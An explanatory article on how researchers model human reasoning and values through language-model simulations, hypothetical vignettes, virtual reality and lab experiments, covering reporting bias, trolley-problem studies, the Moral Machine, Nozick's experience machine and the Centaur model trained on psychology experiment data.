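# Simulated settings and second-hand sources in models of human thought and values

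## What a model of people needs in order to describe them

Psychologists, economists and survey researchers who study how people reason or what they value seldom observe them in everyday life. They bring volunteers into a laboratory, or ask them what they would do in a situation described in a few sentences (a *vignette*). In the 2020s, a growing number have put the same questions to a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to generate text, and analysed the output as if people had written it.

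Simulated settings and second-hand sources are separate practices. A simulated setting puts real people in an artificial situation. A student in an economics experiment, for example, has real motives but plays for small sums against a stranger on a screen. When researchers use second-hand sources, they build a model from a *source*, such as interviews, laboratory choices, demographic descriptions, old books, novels or assumptions about an ideal reasoner. The model's answers then stand in for those of the *target population*, the real people whom the study is meant to describe. The two practices often occur in the same project, since a model that learns from laboratory choices also learns any effects the laboratory had on those choices.

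Researchers' reasons for simulating respondents are mostly practical. A model returns thousands of answers quickly and cheaply, and Hullman, Broska and colleagues list other claimed advantages in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Simulated respondents do not tire of long questionnaires, and they might stand in for people of the past or for elites and small minorities, who are hard to recruit. For ethical reasons, Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues, in *AI and the transformation of social science research* (2023), proposed using models to study violence and online sexual predators, where taking part could traumatise a person.

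Much of the appeal of simulation lies in people who cannot be surveyed, such as sixteenth-century peasants, but nobody can check a simulated peasant against real ones, as they could a simulated undergraduate. Researchers usually test a model where human answers exist and then rely on it where they do not. Hullman and colleagues think this is good enough for exploring ideas but not for confirming a hypothesis. In the largest test they review, which covered 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

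### Valid measures, valid generalisations and WEIRD samples

A measure has *construct validity* when it captures what it is named for. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrated this with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use that correlation to predict sweating without interpreting it, but calling X a measure of proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. To decide, the psychologist has to find out what else X correlates with. If X also correlates with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, the ambition interpretation becomes hard to defend.

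When a language model rates a lie in a vignette as wrong, the rating may reflect a moral outlook the model learned from its source, or just a habit of cautious answering that its developers instilled. We can't tell which from the rating alone.

*External validity* concerns whether a result holds for people and situations outside the study. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) distinguish between generalisability, which concerns inferences from a sample to the population it came from, and transportability, which concerns inferences to a different population. They consider transporting a result harder in general. Most uses of language models require it, because the people who wrote the training text were never a sample of the people under study.

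A randomized experiment can lack both construct and external validity, as *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) shows with a fictional case. A court in Riverside, California, mails reminder postcards to people with a jury summons. Half the cards, chosen at random, mention fines or imprisonment, and these raise turnout by 10%. The researchers conclude that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. But the threatening cards also have more text, and the extra length might have raised turnout, so the study lacks construct validity. When the researchers repeat the study in richer Orange County, the threatening card has no effect, so their claim is also too broad and lacks external validity.

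Psychology has long had its own difficulty applying findings from one population to others. Most participants come from societies that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cite a count of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. Their review of comparative studies found that WEIRD participants are often outliers, in areas as different as fairness, moral reasoning and visual illusions.

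The pool of participants has not widened much. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023 and classed 67.6% as Western. Another 13.1% had no reported country, so the Western share among samples of known origin is about 78%. These journals differ from those in the earlier count, so the two figures do not establish a trend. A model trained on psychology experiments learns from this pool, and comparisons with opinion surveys show a similar Western lean in general-purpose language models.

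### From a population to a model's answer

Several steps separate a population from the answer that a language model gives on its behalf, and something can drop out at each.

People do and think a great deal that they never put into words. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that internet text reflects what people say on the internet, which is a poor record of what they say elsewhere, think or do. Grossmann and colleagues compare such text to the shadows in Plato's cave. A novel or an advice column carries its author's theory of why people behave as they do, and the theory may be wrong.

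Some people appear in the written record only through what outsiders wrote about them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four language models from separate organisations misrepresent minority writing systems in the same way, and traces the error to five centuries of unequal power over "who could write about whom". The models' agreement is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because developers draw on overlapping parts of the web and may filter them in similar ways, which could also produce a shared error. Under either explanation, a better model design would not fix the error.

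More writing is lost over time as families throw out letters and websites close, and the archives that remain over-represent people with education and access to print. Developers choose training text from what is left, and many start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English made up 42.08% of one of its late-2025 releases and Russian, the next most common language, 6.48%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). Developers of the major commercial models do not publish the final mix of their training text, so outside researchers cannot work out how far any group's share of that text differs from its share of the population.

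The chosen text is used for *pretraining*. The program processes a passage piece by piece, assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the piece that actually followed would have received a higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, it can continue almost any passage plausibly. An opinion's influence on the program depends on how often and in what contexts it appears in the text, not on how many people hold it.

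*Post-training* turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good replies, then collect ratings of its own replies and adjust it to make well-rated kinds more likely. The assistant ends up with the manners and opinions that developers and raters prefer. Grossmann and colleagues describe engineers as tuning models towards the world that "should be", which is reasonable for a product but a problem when researchers use the model to study prejudice. Anthis and colleagues mention an experiment in which GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, was more trusting than people in a game of trust. It also obeyed when simply told to trust the other player, whereas people did not. Anthis and colleagues suspect that training for agreeableness explains this, but they did not test it. Grossmann and colleagues want researchers to have access to models that have only been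 pretrained, which would remove this distortion but none of the earlier ones.

The *prompt*, the text that a user gives to the finished model, comes last. It supplies an opening for the model to continue, without changing any of the model's internal numbers. Small differences in wording can change the answers a good deal. Anthis and colleagues warn about prompts that state a demographic identity, such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". This might evoke text by such men, but it might as easily evoke blog posts about ethnicity.

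### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme introduced the term *reporting bias* for the way text misstates how often things happen, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They worked on programs that gather common knowledge by counting statements, on the assumption that what people often write is usually true. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Their own extraction program, Knext, found almost a million statements that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

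They give two reasons. People leave out what a listener can work out unaided, a principle the philosopher Paul Grice had set out decades earlier, and they dwell on what interests them. So people rarely mention that a pencil is yellow, but they do mention that one is blue. The distortion also varies with genre, since sports pages and encyclopedias omit different things. It can lead to false conclusions. Cyc, a large hand-built database of general knowledge, once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in it from that period was.

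For one pair of events Gordon and Van Durme had real-world counts to set beside the text. The United States recorded 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 aeroplane crashes, yet plane crashes had 603,933 mentions in the web text against 269,158 for motorcycles. Dividing mentions by crashes shows that a plane crash attracted some 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash. (Many of those mentions will concern other countries, other years or films, so only the order of magnitude means anything.)

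Opinions are open to the same arithmetic. Suppose that a share *p* of a population holds some view, and that its holders write *w* times as much on the subject as everyone else. For every unit of text from an ordinary person, the holders contribute *pw* in total and the others 1 − *p*. The view's share of the text, *q*, is then

*q* = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 5% and *w* = 10, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. A view held by one person in twenty therefore appears in about a third of the text. A model that reproduced its training text faithfully would express the view about a third of the time, and so would misrepresent how common it is among people.

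The formula does not include the amount of text, so collecting more of the same kind does not change *q*. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models that learn from captioned images. People rarely state in a caption what is to the left of what, and the paper estimates that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions, actually describe a spatial relation. Neither more data nor greater size produced reliable spatial reasoning in the models tested, and captions translated from other languages did not help. The tested models with published training data are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The caption counts are stronger evidence because they concern how people write.

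### What reweighting can recover

If *w* is known, the distortion is reversible. Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *w*(1 − *q*))

Putting in *q* = 34.5% and *w* = 10 returns the original 5%. In effect, each sentence by a holder of the view counts a tenth as much as a sentence by anyone else. But the result is accurate only if *w* is. An analyst who believed *w* was 5 would report 9.5% from the same text, and one who believed it was 20 would report 2.6%.

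Official statistics provide *w* for crashes, but similar counts seldom exist for opinions, because a census records people's age and region, not what they think of lying. Researchers can weight by age and region instead, as pollsters do, but this corrects the estimate only if people in each group who write a lot think like those who write little. That is doubtful on a contested subject, because strong feeling is one reason people write.

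The other way to learn the size of the error is to ask people. In the statistical calibration that Hullman and colleagues recommend, researchers put the same questions to a human sample and a model, then use the discrepancy to correct a much larger set of model answers. Under stated assumptions, the corrected estimate is unbiased. It can also be more precise than one from the human sample alone, and the gain depends on how well the model predicts people's answers. Calibration still requires a human sample that represents the target population.

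Groups that left very little text are hard to estimate even when the weights are right. If a group makes up 20% of a population but wrote 0.1% of the surviving text, each of its sentences has to count about 250 times as much as a sentence by anyone else. The estimate for a fifth of the population then depends on a few writers, who were probably unusual in having written at all.

When a group left no text, *w* is zero, so *q* is zero whatever the value of *p*. The text would look the same whether the group was 1% of the population or 60%. Solving the formula for *p* gives zero divided by zero, and weighting can't help because there are no sentences from the group to weight.

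Text sometimes contains indirect traces of what writers leave out. Gordon and Van Durme noticed that writers presuppose facts they never state. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two. This works for facts that writers share with everyone else. It works much less well for the opinions of people who did not write, because the traces they left are in other people's sentences and carry those people's assumptions. If members of the group are alive, researchers can collect what is missing. Kamath and colleagues found that annotators given suitable instructions mentioned positions and numbers two to three times as often for the same pictures. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* calls for new descriptions of minority scripts in their speakers' own voices, a slow job that it says nobody can automate.

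## Human choices in thought experiments, virtual reality and real life

Researchers don't need to reconstruct a target population from text when its members are alive and willing to answer. But participants still answer in a setting someone designed, and their answers may differ from what they would do elsewhere or from what they value.

The best-known setting in moral psychology is the trolley problem, a vignette that the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The participant can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Psychologists call pulling the lever the *consequentialist* choice, because it is based on results, and they call leaving it alone the *deontological* choice, because it follows a rule against causing harm.

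The trolley problem is simple enough that a researcher can change one detail and keep the rest the same. In the original version, pulling a lever diverts a trolley away from five people and toward one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever and most refuse to push, although both actions kill one person to save five. The difference must come from the way the one person dies. Real emergencies differ in too many ways at once for anyone to learn this by comparing them.

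The bare scenario also leaves out much of what a real choice involves. A participant knows for certain that the five will die and that the lever works, which nobody standing beside a real track would know. The participant makes the choice by ticking a form and faces no consequences for it. Nobody pleads beforehand or asks for an explanation afterwards. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* summarises a related criticism that Bauman and colleagues made in 2014, that people find such dilemmas hard to take seriously and hardly ever meet anything like them in everyday life.

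### A dilemma with live mice

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a trolley problem meant to seem real to students. Each student entered a laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The timer started immediately. When it ran out, no mouse received a shock, and a second experimenter explained the deception.

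Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of another 83 students who read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would not press it. Students were therefore about twice as likely to refuse to harm the single mouse when they only read about the situation as when they faced it.

All the students had also rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several in ten hypothetical dilemmas. Among those who only read about the mice, students who approved more of sacrifice were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relation). Among those who faced the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. But students who approved more of sacrifice doubted their decision less, felt less uncomfortable about it, and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner.

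The contrast between the two odds ratios is weaker evidence than it looks, because a relation can be significant in one group and not in the other even if it is equally strong in both. Two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, tested for a difference between the groups and found no significant one. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept this but reply that the study was too small for the test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. Timing could also have contributed to the contrast. The students who only read about the mice did so straight after rating the ten dilemmas, when it was easy to stay consistent, whereas the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later.

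It is also unclear how far the students believed in the shocks. Only 12 were certain that the mice were safe, but on average the students put the chance of no shock at 55%. They were still uncomfortable, at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they allowed for scepticism. But a student who half expects a trick is in a different position from someone who knows that an animal is about to suffer.

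Surprisingly, fewer people refused to harm the animals when they were real than when they were imaginary. The *dual-process model*, an influential account in moral psychology, holds that emotion drives the refusal to harm and deliberation drives the consequentialist choice. Real animals should arouse more emotion, so the model predicts more refusals. Bostyn and colleagues could only guess at the reason for the result. People with no experience of such a choice may misjudge their own inclinations, or they may refuse in the hypothetical case because refusing makes them look good.

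### Real money and human pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which people weighed personal gain against harm to someone else. Each participant in Cambridge received £20 and made 20 decisions. In each one, paying £1 cancelled an electric shock to another person, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. At the end, the participant could multiply the remaining money by up to ten, for a possible £200. The participants had met the other person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, and had felt a mild sample shock themselves. The reactions they then watched on video were recordings of real shocks.

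The 20 people who made these decisions kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. In a survey of 88 other people, 74% wrongly expected participants to inflict less harm when the money and the shocks were real.

Most of the original discrepancy seems to come from how little the short vignette told people, rather than from the temptation of real money. In a second experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave one group a longer description, had another work through all 20 decisions on a computer, and put a third through the whole procedure, including the meeting and the sample shock, while telling them that the money and the shocks were imaginary. The amount kept rose with each added layer of detail, and in the third group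 it did not differ significantly from the amount kept for real. That group had only 15 people and the real one 20, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the original gap of £11 had disappeared. The short vignette had also asked a single question, whether to spend the £20 on sparing the other person or keep it, so people could not easily keep a little money on each of 20 decisions.

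Bostyn's group later replaced the mice with people. In Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and redirecting it to a third. This time the shocks were real. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that to redirect the shock, a participant had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted these choices "moderately" according to the paper's abstract, but only very modestly according to Bostyn's account.

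Every participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, most of them to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not predict the second. That is consistent with a third of people switching if about 79% redirected the shock on each occasion, because two unrelated choices at that rate would differ 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33%, of the time. Participants' reasons went beyond harm and rules. Some thought that two people in pain at least had each other. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left it to fate. The standard vignette has no second round and no victims who can keep each other company, so these considerations can't affect its results.

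Details that affect people's choices in hypothetical dilemmas may also have no effect in real ones. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people who felt physically closer to a potential victim were less willing to sacrifice that person. But Bostyn's group varied participants' actual distance from the people awaiting the shocks and found no significant effect on what participants chose.

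*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) has the longest interval between hypothetical and real choices. Dickinson traced 301 people who had answered trolley problems online four to five years earlier and gave them 15 new ones, in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. Each track held zero to five bonuses. People who had always chosen the fewest deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the smaller loss of money in the new one.

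That figure includes cases with one empty track, where either diverting the trolley or leaving it alone cost nobody a bonus. A wrong answer there suggests inattention or spite, and people who pay attention once will probably do so again. When Dickinson kept only the dilemmas, in which someone's bonus was at stake on each track, the advantage fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant.

The findings on prediction conflict less than they first appear to, because all three studies would fit a weak relation between what people say about dilemmas and what they do in them. The mouse study would probably have detected an odds ratio of 1.74 or more but could easily have missed a smaller one, and the 1.35 it observed is in the same direction as the later results. Such a relation would be too weak to predict what any one person will do.

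How often people act also depends on who they are and what is at stake. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) point to their own earlier experiments, in which real meals for children were at stake. In one, 80% of British participants and 49% of Chinese participants took meals from one child to save those of several others. Bostyn and Roets object that these children received extra meals whatever the participant did, so nobody ended up worse off than before the experiment. That may explain why the rates differ from those in experiments with mice, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two countries.

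### Acting in virtual reality

Ethics committees do not allow researchers to stage a fatal accident, so some simulate one. The participant wears a headset or watches a screen, sees the trolley coming, hears the people on the track and has a few seconds to act.

Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, gave participants the same dilemmas as text in one session and as a desktop simulation in another. Many who refused in text to sacrifice one person to save others made that sacrifice in the simulation, although the size of the gap depended on which session came first. Participants also showed more physiological arousal during the simulation. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual morality*, simulated the footbridge dilemma, in which the participant has to push someone. Participants again chose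 the sacrifice more often in the simulation than in text, and their heart rates were higher.

In both cases, as with the mice, the more arousing setting produced more consequentialist choices, which again goes against a simple version of the dual-process model. An earlier simulation with 147 participants, by Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues (2012), fits the model better. About nine in ten participants chose the outcome in which five people survived, and those who were more aroused were less likely to do so. These findings do not contradict each other, because the most upset people within one setting may be the most likely to hold back, even if a more vivid setting makes the group as a whole more willing to act.

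A simulation restores the time pressure and some of the bodily action, but not the stakes. Participants know that nobody will die, and a person may push a virtual man just to see what happens. Bostyn and colleagues noted in 2018 that no one had checked virtual choices against real ones, so greater vividness did not prove greater accuracy. Their own result gives some support to the simulations, though it came from a different dilemma with different victims.

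In his obedience experiments of the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know it, and 65% went on to the maximum of 450 volts. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, use this figure to illustrate the danger of building a broad theory on one experimental set-up, since Milgram also ran many lesser-known variants. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, for instance, only about a fifth of the volunteers went to the maximum.

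Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's procedure with a computer-generated woman as the victim. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. The 11 who communicated with her only through text all gave the full 20 shocks. Of the 23 who saw and heard her protest and demand to stop, 17 gave all 20 and six stopped early. Heart rate and skin conductance measurements showed that this second group was under stress, which suggests they responded partly as if the situation were real.

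The obedience of those 17 people is not comparable to Milgram's 65%, because someone who goes on shocking a character they know to be imaginary has done nothing wrong and has no strong reason to stop. The signs of stress are more informative. A simulated person can evoke a bodily response that the participant's beliefs do not justify, which makes virtual reality a reasonable tool for studying how people react to another's distress. Whether they would obey an order to hurt someone is a separate question, because that choice depends on believing that someone will be hurt.

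### Whether a vignette should predict action

Several psychologists reply that trolley problems were never meant to predict behaviour. Bialek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What is the right question for moral psychology to answer?*, argue that few people will ever have to make such a choice, but that we all judge those who do. A patient's family has opinions about how a doctor rations treatment even if none of them could do the doctor's job. Bostyn and Roets agree that these judgements are worth studying for their own sake. But they think such situations are more common than their critics suppose, since even a white lie is a small wrong done for a greater good.

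Two other commentators, Plunkett and Greene, say that trolley research aims to explain why the same person reacts differently to the lever and the footbridge, rather than how people differ from one another. The psychologist Paul Conway argues similarly in the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, where he compares the research to studying how people choose a flat. In his view, the useful question is why someone chose one flat over another, which can be answered without a theory of "apartmentness". Conway concedes that the method would be broken if dilemmas were a referendum on abstract philosophical principles.

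This defence works for the footbridge effect, which is a difference between two judgements and can be real even if nobody on a bridge would act as they answered. It does not cover the many trolley studies that compare people, such as those finding that people with psychopathic traits approve more of sacrifice. Some readers took this finding to mean that consequentialist choices come from a lack of empathy. The mouse study found the same correlation in hypothetical dilemmas, but psychopathic traits had no meaningful relation to what students did in front of the cages. Dickinson similarly found that sadism, narcissism and related traits predicted immoral answers to his hypothetical dilemmas, but not immoral choices once other people's money was at risk. The earlier correlations may therefore describe little more than how certain people answer vignettes.

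Real behaviour is not automatically a better guide to values than hypothetical answers. A participant who kept £12.52 while someone else received shocks may have gone home thinking it was the wrong thing to do. If so, the hypothetical answer expressed the person's values and the real choice departed from them. The available studies mostly can't show whether this happened, because they measure judgement and action in different cases. Colman and colleagues complain that Bostyn's group never asked the students whether shocking the single mouse was right. The students rated how appropriate a sacrifice was in the ten earlier dilemmas, but had to act when faced with the cages, and someone can sincerely approve of an act and still be unable to carry it out. A study that measured both judgement and action in the same real choice could show whether people had changed their minds or had failed to do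 what they still thought was right.

### Forced choices in the Moral Machine

When a vignette is used to measure judgement, the answers it allows matter as much as its story. The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Each scene offered two outcomes, such as hitting an elderly man or swerving into a child, and the visitor had to choose one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

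These visitors came because the site interested them, not because anyone had sampled them, and those who gave their details were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Forty million answers from such a group give a very precise estimate of what that group thinks. Weighting the answers by age and sex has the same problem as weighting text by its writers.

The forced choice is a separate problem that a better sample would not solve. The paper measured each preference as a difference in probability, and found that young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Suppose that a share *s* of visitors always spare the young person and the rest, who think age should not count, choose at random. The young person then survives with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 and the old one with probability (1 − *s*)/2, so the difference is *s*. A gap of 49 points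 could therefore mean that about half the visitors always favour the young and the other half think age should not count. It could also mean that every visitor spares the young person about three times in four. And a visitor who thinks a car should ignore age, but always spares the young person because the site demands an answer, gives the same answers as one who wants the rule written into law.

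In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people answer that the car should treat both parties equally, an option the original question lacked. Most people chose it for features such as age, sex and social status. The original question had measured which way people lean when they must discriminate, but policymakers first need to know whether people want cars to discriminate at all.

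In the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences need not decide ethical policy, but that people will not buy or tolerate self-driving cars that follow rules they find repugnant. This is a fair reason to collect opinions, but a weaker reason to collect them with a forced choice, because a public that wants equal treatment might find a rule favouring the young repugnant, and the site gave visitors no way to say so. Equal treatment also does not fully determine what a car should do. When a car cannot avoid hitting someone, people who chose equality may disagree about whether it should stay on course, pick at random or save the larger group.

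### The experience machine and attachment to the status quo

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to ask what people value. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, indistinguishable from real ones, while they floated in a tank. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. If people valued only pleasant experience, they should plug in. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

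Most people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, including 84% of those surveyed in Weijers (2014), *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* But refusing also means keeping one's current life, and people often prefer what they already have simply because they have it. To separate this preference from regard for reality, De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, reversed the vignette. He told students that they had mistakenly been living inside such a machine and could stay or return to reality. Anyone who refused Nozick's offer purely out of regard for reality should now choose to return.

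When De Brigard told students only that their real lives were quite different from the ones they knew, 46% chose to stay. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% stayed, as did half of those told they were really rich artists living in Monaco. These were small groups at one American university, so a difference of a few points between them means nothing.

A rough calculation shows how much of Nozick's result the status quo might explain. Suppose that a share *r* of people choose reality in either version, a share *m* choose the machine in either version, and a share *s* stay where they are. The refusals in Nozick's version then come from *r* + *s*, which is 84%, and the stayers in De Brigard's neutral version from *m* + *s*, which is 46%. The three shares add up to 100%, so

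*s* = 0.84 + 0.46 − 1 = 0.30

This leaves *r* at 54% and *m* at 16%. The two figures come from different samples and differently worded vignettes, so the result is only illustrative. On these numbers, attachment to the status quo accounts for about a third of the refusals, and slightly more than half of people would choose reality even if it meant giving up everything familiar. De Brigard's finding therefore weakens Nozick's argument but does not overturn it.

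Even the 30% may not be mere inertia. Someone who stays in the machine keeps a marriage, friends and memories, or what has always seemed to be those things, and may care about them rather than about avoiding change. The Monaco version gives this reading some support, since 50% left for wealth in Monaco and 54% left for an unspecified reality. If people only wanted the pleasanter life, more of them should have left for Monaco.

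Weijers tried to remove the participant's own attachments by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine, and opinion split almost evenly. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, varied the device instead, and found that more people were willing to take a pill that improved their experiences than to enter the machine. A person who takes the pill stays among other people and out of a tank, so part of the refusal to enter the machine may be a fear of isolation or of the tank itself. In Nozick's vignette, a person leaves their attachments, is isolated and enters a tank, all while losing the contact with reality that he wanted to test. Researchers can't tell from a single percentage which of these people care about, but they can narrow it down by testing versions that each change one thing.

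## Centaur, a model trained on laboratory choices

Many psychologists publish the raw records of their experiments, which list what each participant chose on every trial. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used such records to train Centaur, a single model of behaviour in many kinds of experiment. Earlier models in cognitive science mostly cover one type of task each. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate people's behaviour in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words.

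### Turning experiments into training text

Binz and colleagues compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, or about 178 per person. Most of it concerns learning and decision-making, and it includes many *bandit* tasks, in which a person repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. The researchers wrote out every experiment as text, with one transcript for each participant's whole session. In an experiment on learning categories, for instance, one line of the transcript shows that the participant saw a big white square, which key they pressed and which category was correct. The next line does the same for a black square.

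They then *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1 70B, a language model pretrained by Meta, by continuing its training on these transcripts. As in pretraining, the model learned from its errors in predicting the text, but only errors on participants' responses counted, so Centaur learned to predict those responses rather than the experimenters' instructions.

Fine-tuning did not change any of Llama's 70 billion original numbers. Inside a language model, each layer multiplies its input **X** by large tables of numbers, **W**. Binz and colleagues left each table alone and added the product of two thin ones, so that the output became

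**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂

where α sets the strength of the addition. **L**₁ has only eight columns and **L**₂ only eight rows. If **W** has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while the two thin tables together hold 2 × 8 × 8,000, or 128,000. Over the whole model the additions came to 0.15% of its size, and training took about five days on one graphics processor. Centaur therefore has two sources: the laboratory choices, and the much larger body of text from which Llama had already learned.

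### Scoring a prediction

To judge a model, Binz and colleagues used the *negative log-likelihood*, which depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to the response the person actually made:

score = −ln *p*

Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines, J and F, and picks J. A model that had given J a probability of 50%, equivalent to guessing, scores 0.69. A model that had given J 80% scores 0.22, and one that had given it 20% scores 1.61. Lower scores are better, and the score rises steeply when a model is confident and wrong. The researchers average these scores over all the choices in a test.

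Even a perfect model would not score zero, because people are not fully consistent. If someone picks J 80% of the time with no further pattern, the best a model can do is assign J a probability of 80% every time. Its average score is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50.

### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10%. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 established models from psychology and statistics, each applied to the tasks it suits. Centaur beat the established models in all but one experiment.

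The researchers then tested Centaur on tasks that were less like its training data. In the *two-step task*, a participant chooses one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other's. Suppose a ship goes to its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. A participant who repeats any successful choice will take the same ship again, but one who thinks about the routes will switch, because the other ship usually goes to that planet. Psych-101 contained this task with spaceships, and the new test replaced them with magic carpets. Another test, Maggie's farm, added a third option to a bandit task that had two in the training data. The last test used problems based on a law school admission test to cover logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

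| Average score (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Established model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Added third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because a response is harder to guess when there are more possible ones. In the first row, Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64% to the response a person gave, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the established models. The improvement is clear, but modest for any single choice.

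Centaur had a somewhat unfair advantage in the comparison with established models. Binz and colleagues fitted each established model with one set of parameters for everybody, so a model of learning assumed the same learning speed for all participants. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, which can reveal that person's habits. On Maggie's farm, the established model used parameters from the two-option task and scored 0.98, compared with 1.10 for guessing among the three options. A psychologist studying Maggie's farm would have refitted the model to that task. Neither limitation applied to Llama, so Centaur's lead over Llama is better evidence that training on experiments helps a model predict new ones.

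Binz and colleagues report similar success in six more kinds of experiment, including the self-driving car dilemmas of the Moral Machine. The time people took to make a choice also correlated more closely with Centaur's uncertainty about it than with the other models' uncertainty.

In a harder kind of test, Centaur had to generate a whole session, building on its own earlier responses instead of a participant's. In one bandit task it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, a difference within the three-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players repeated choices that had been rewarded, some chose according to where each option was likely to lead, and some did a mixture of both. All three patterns also appear among real people.

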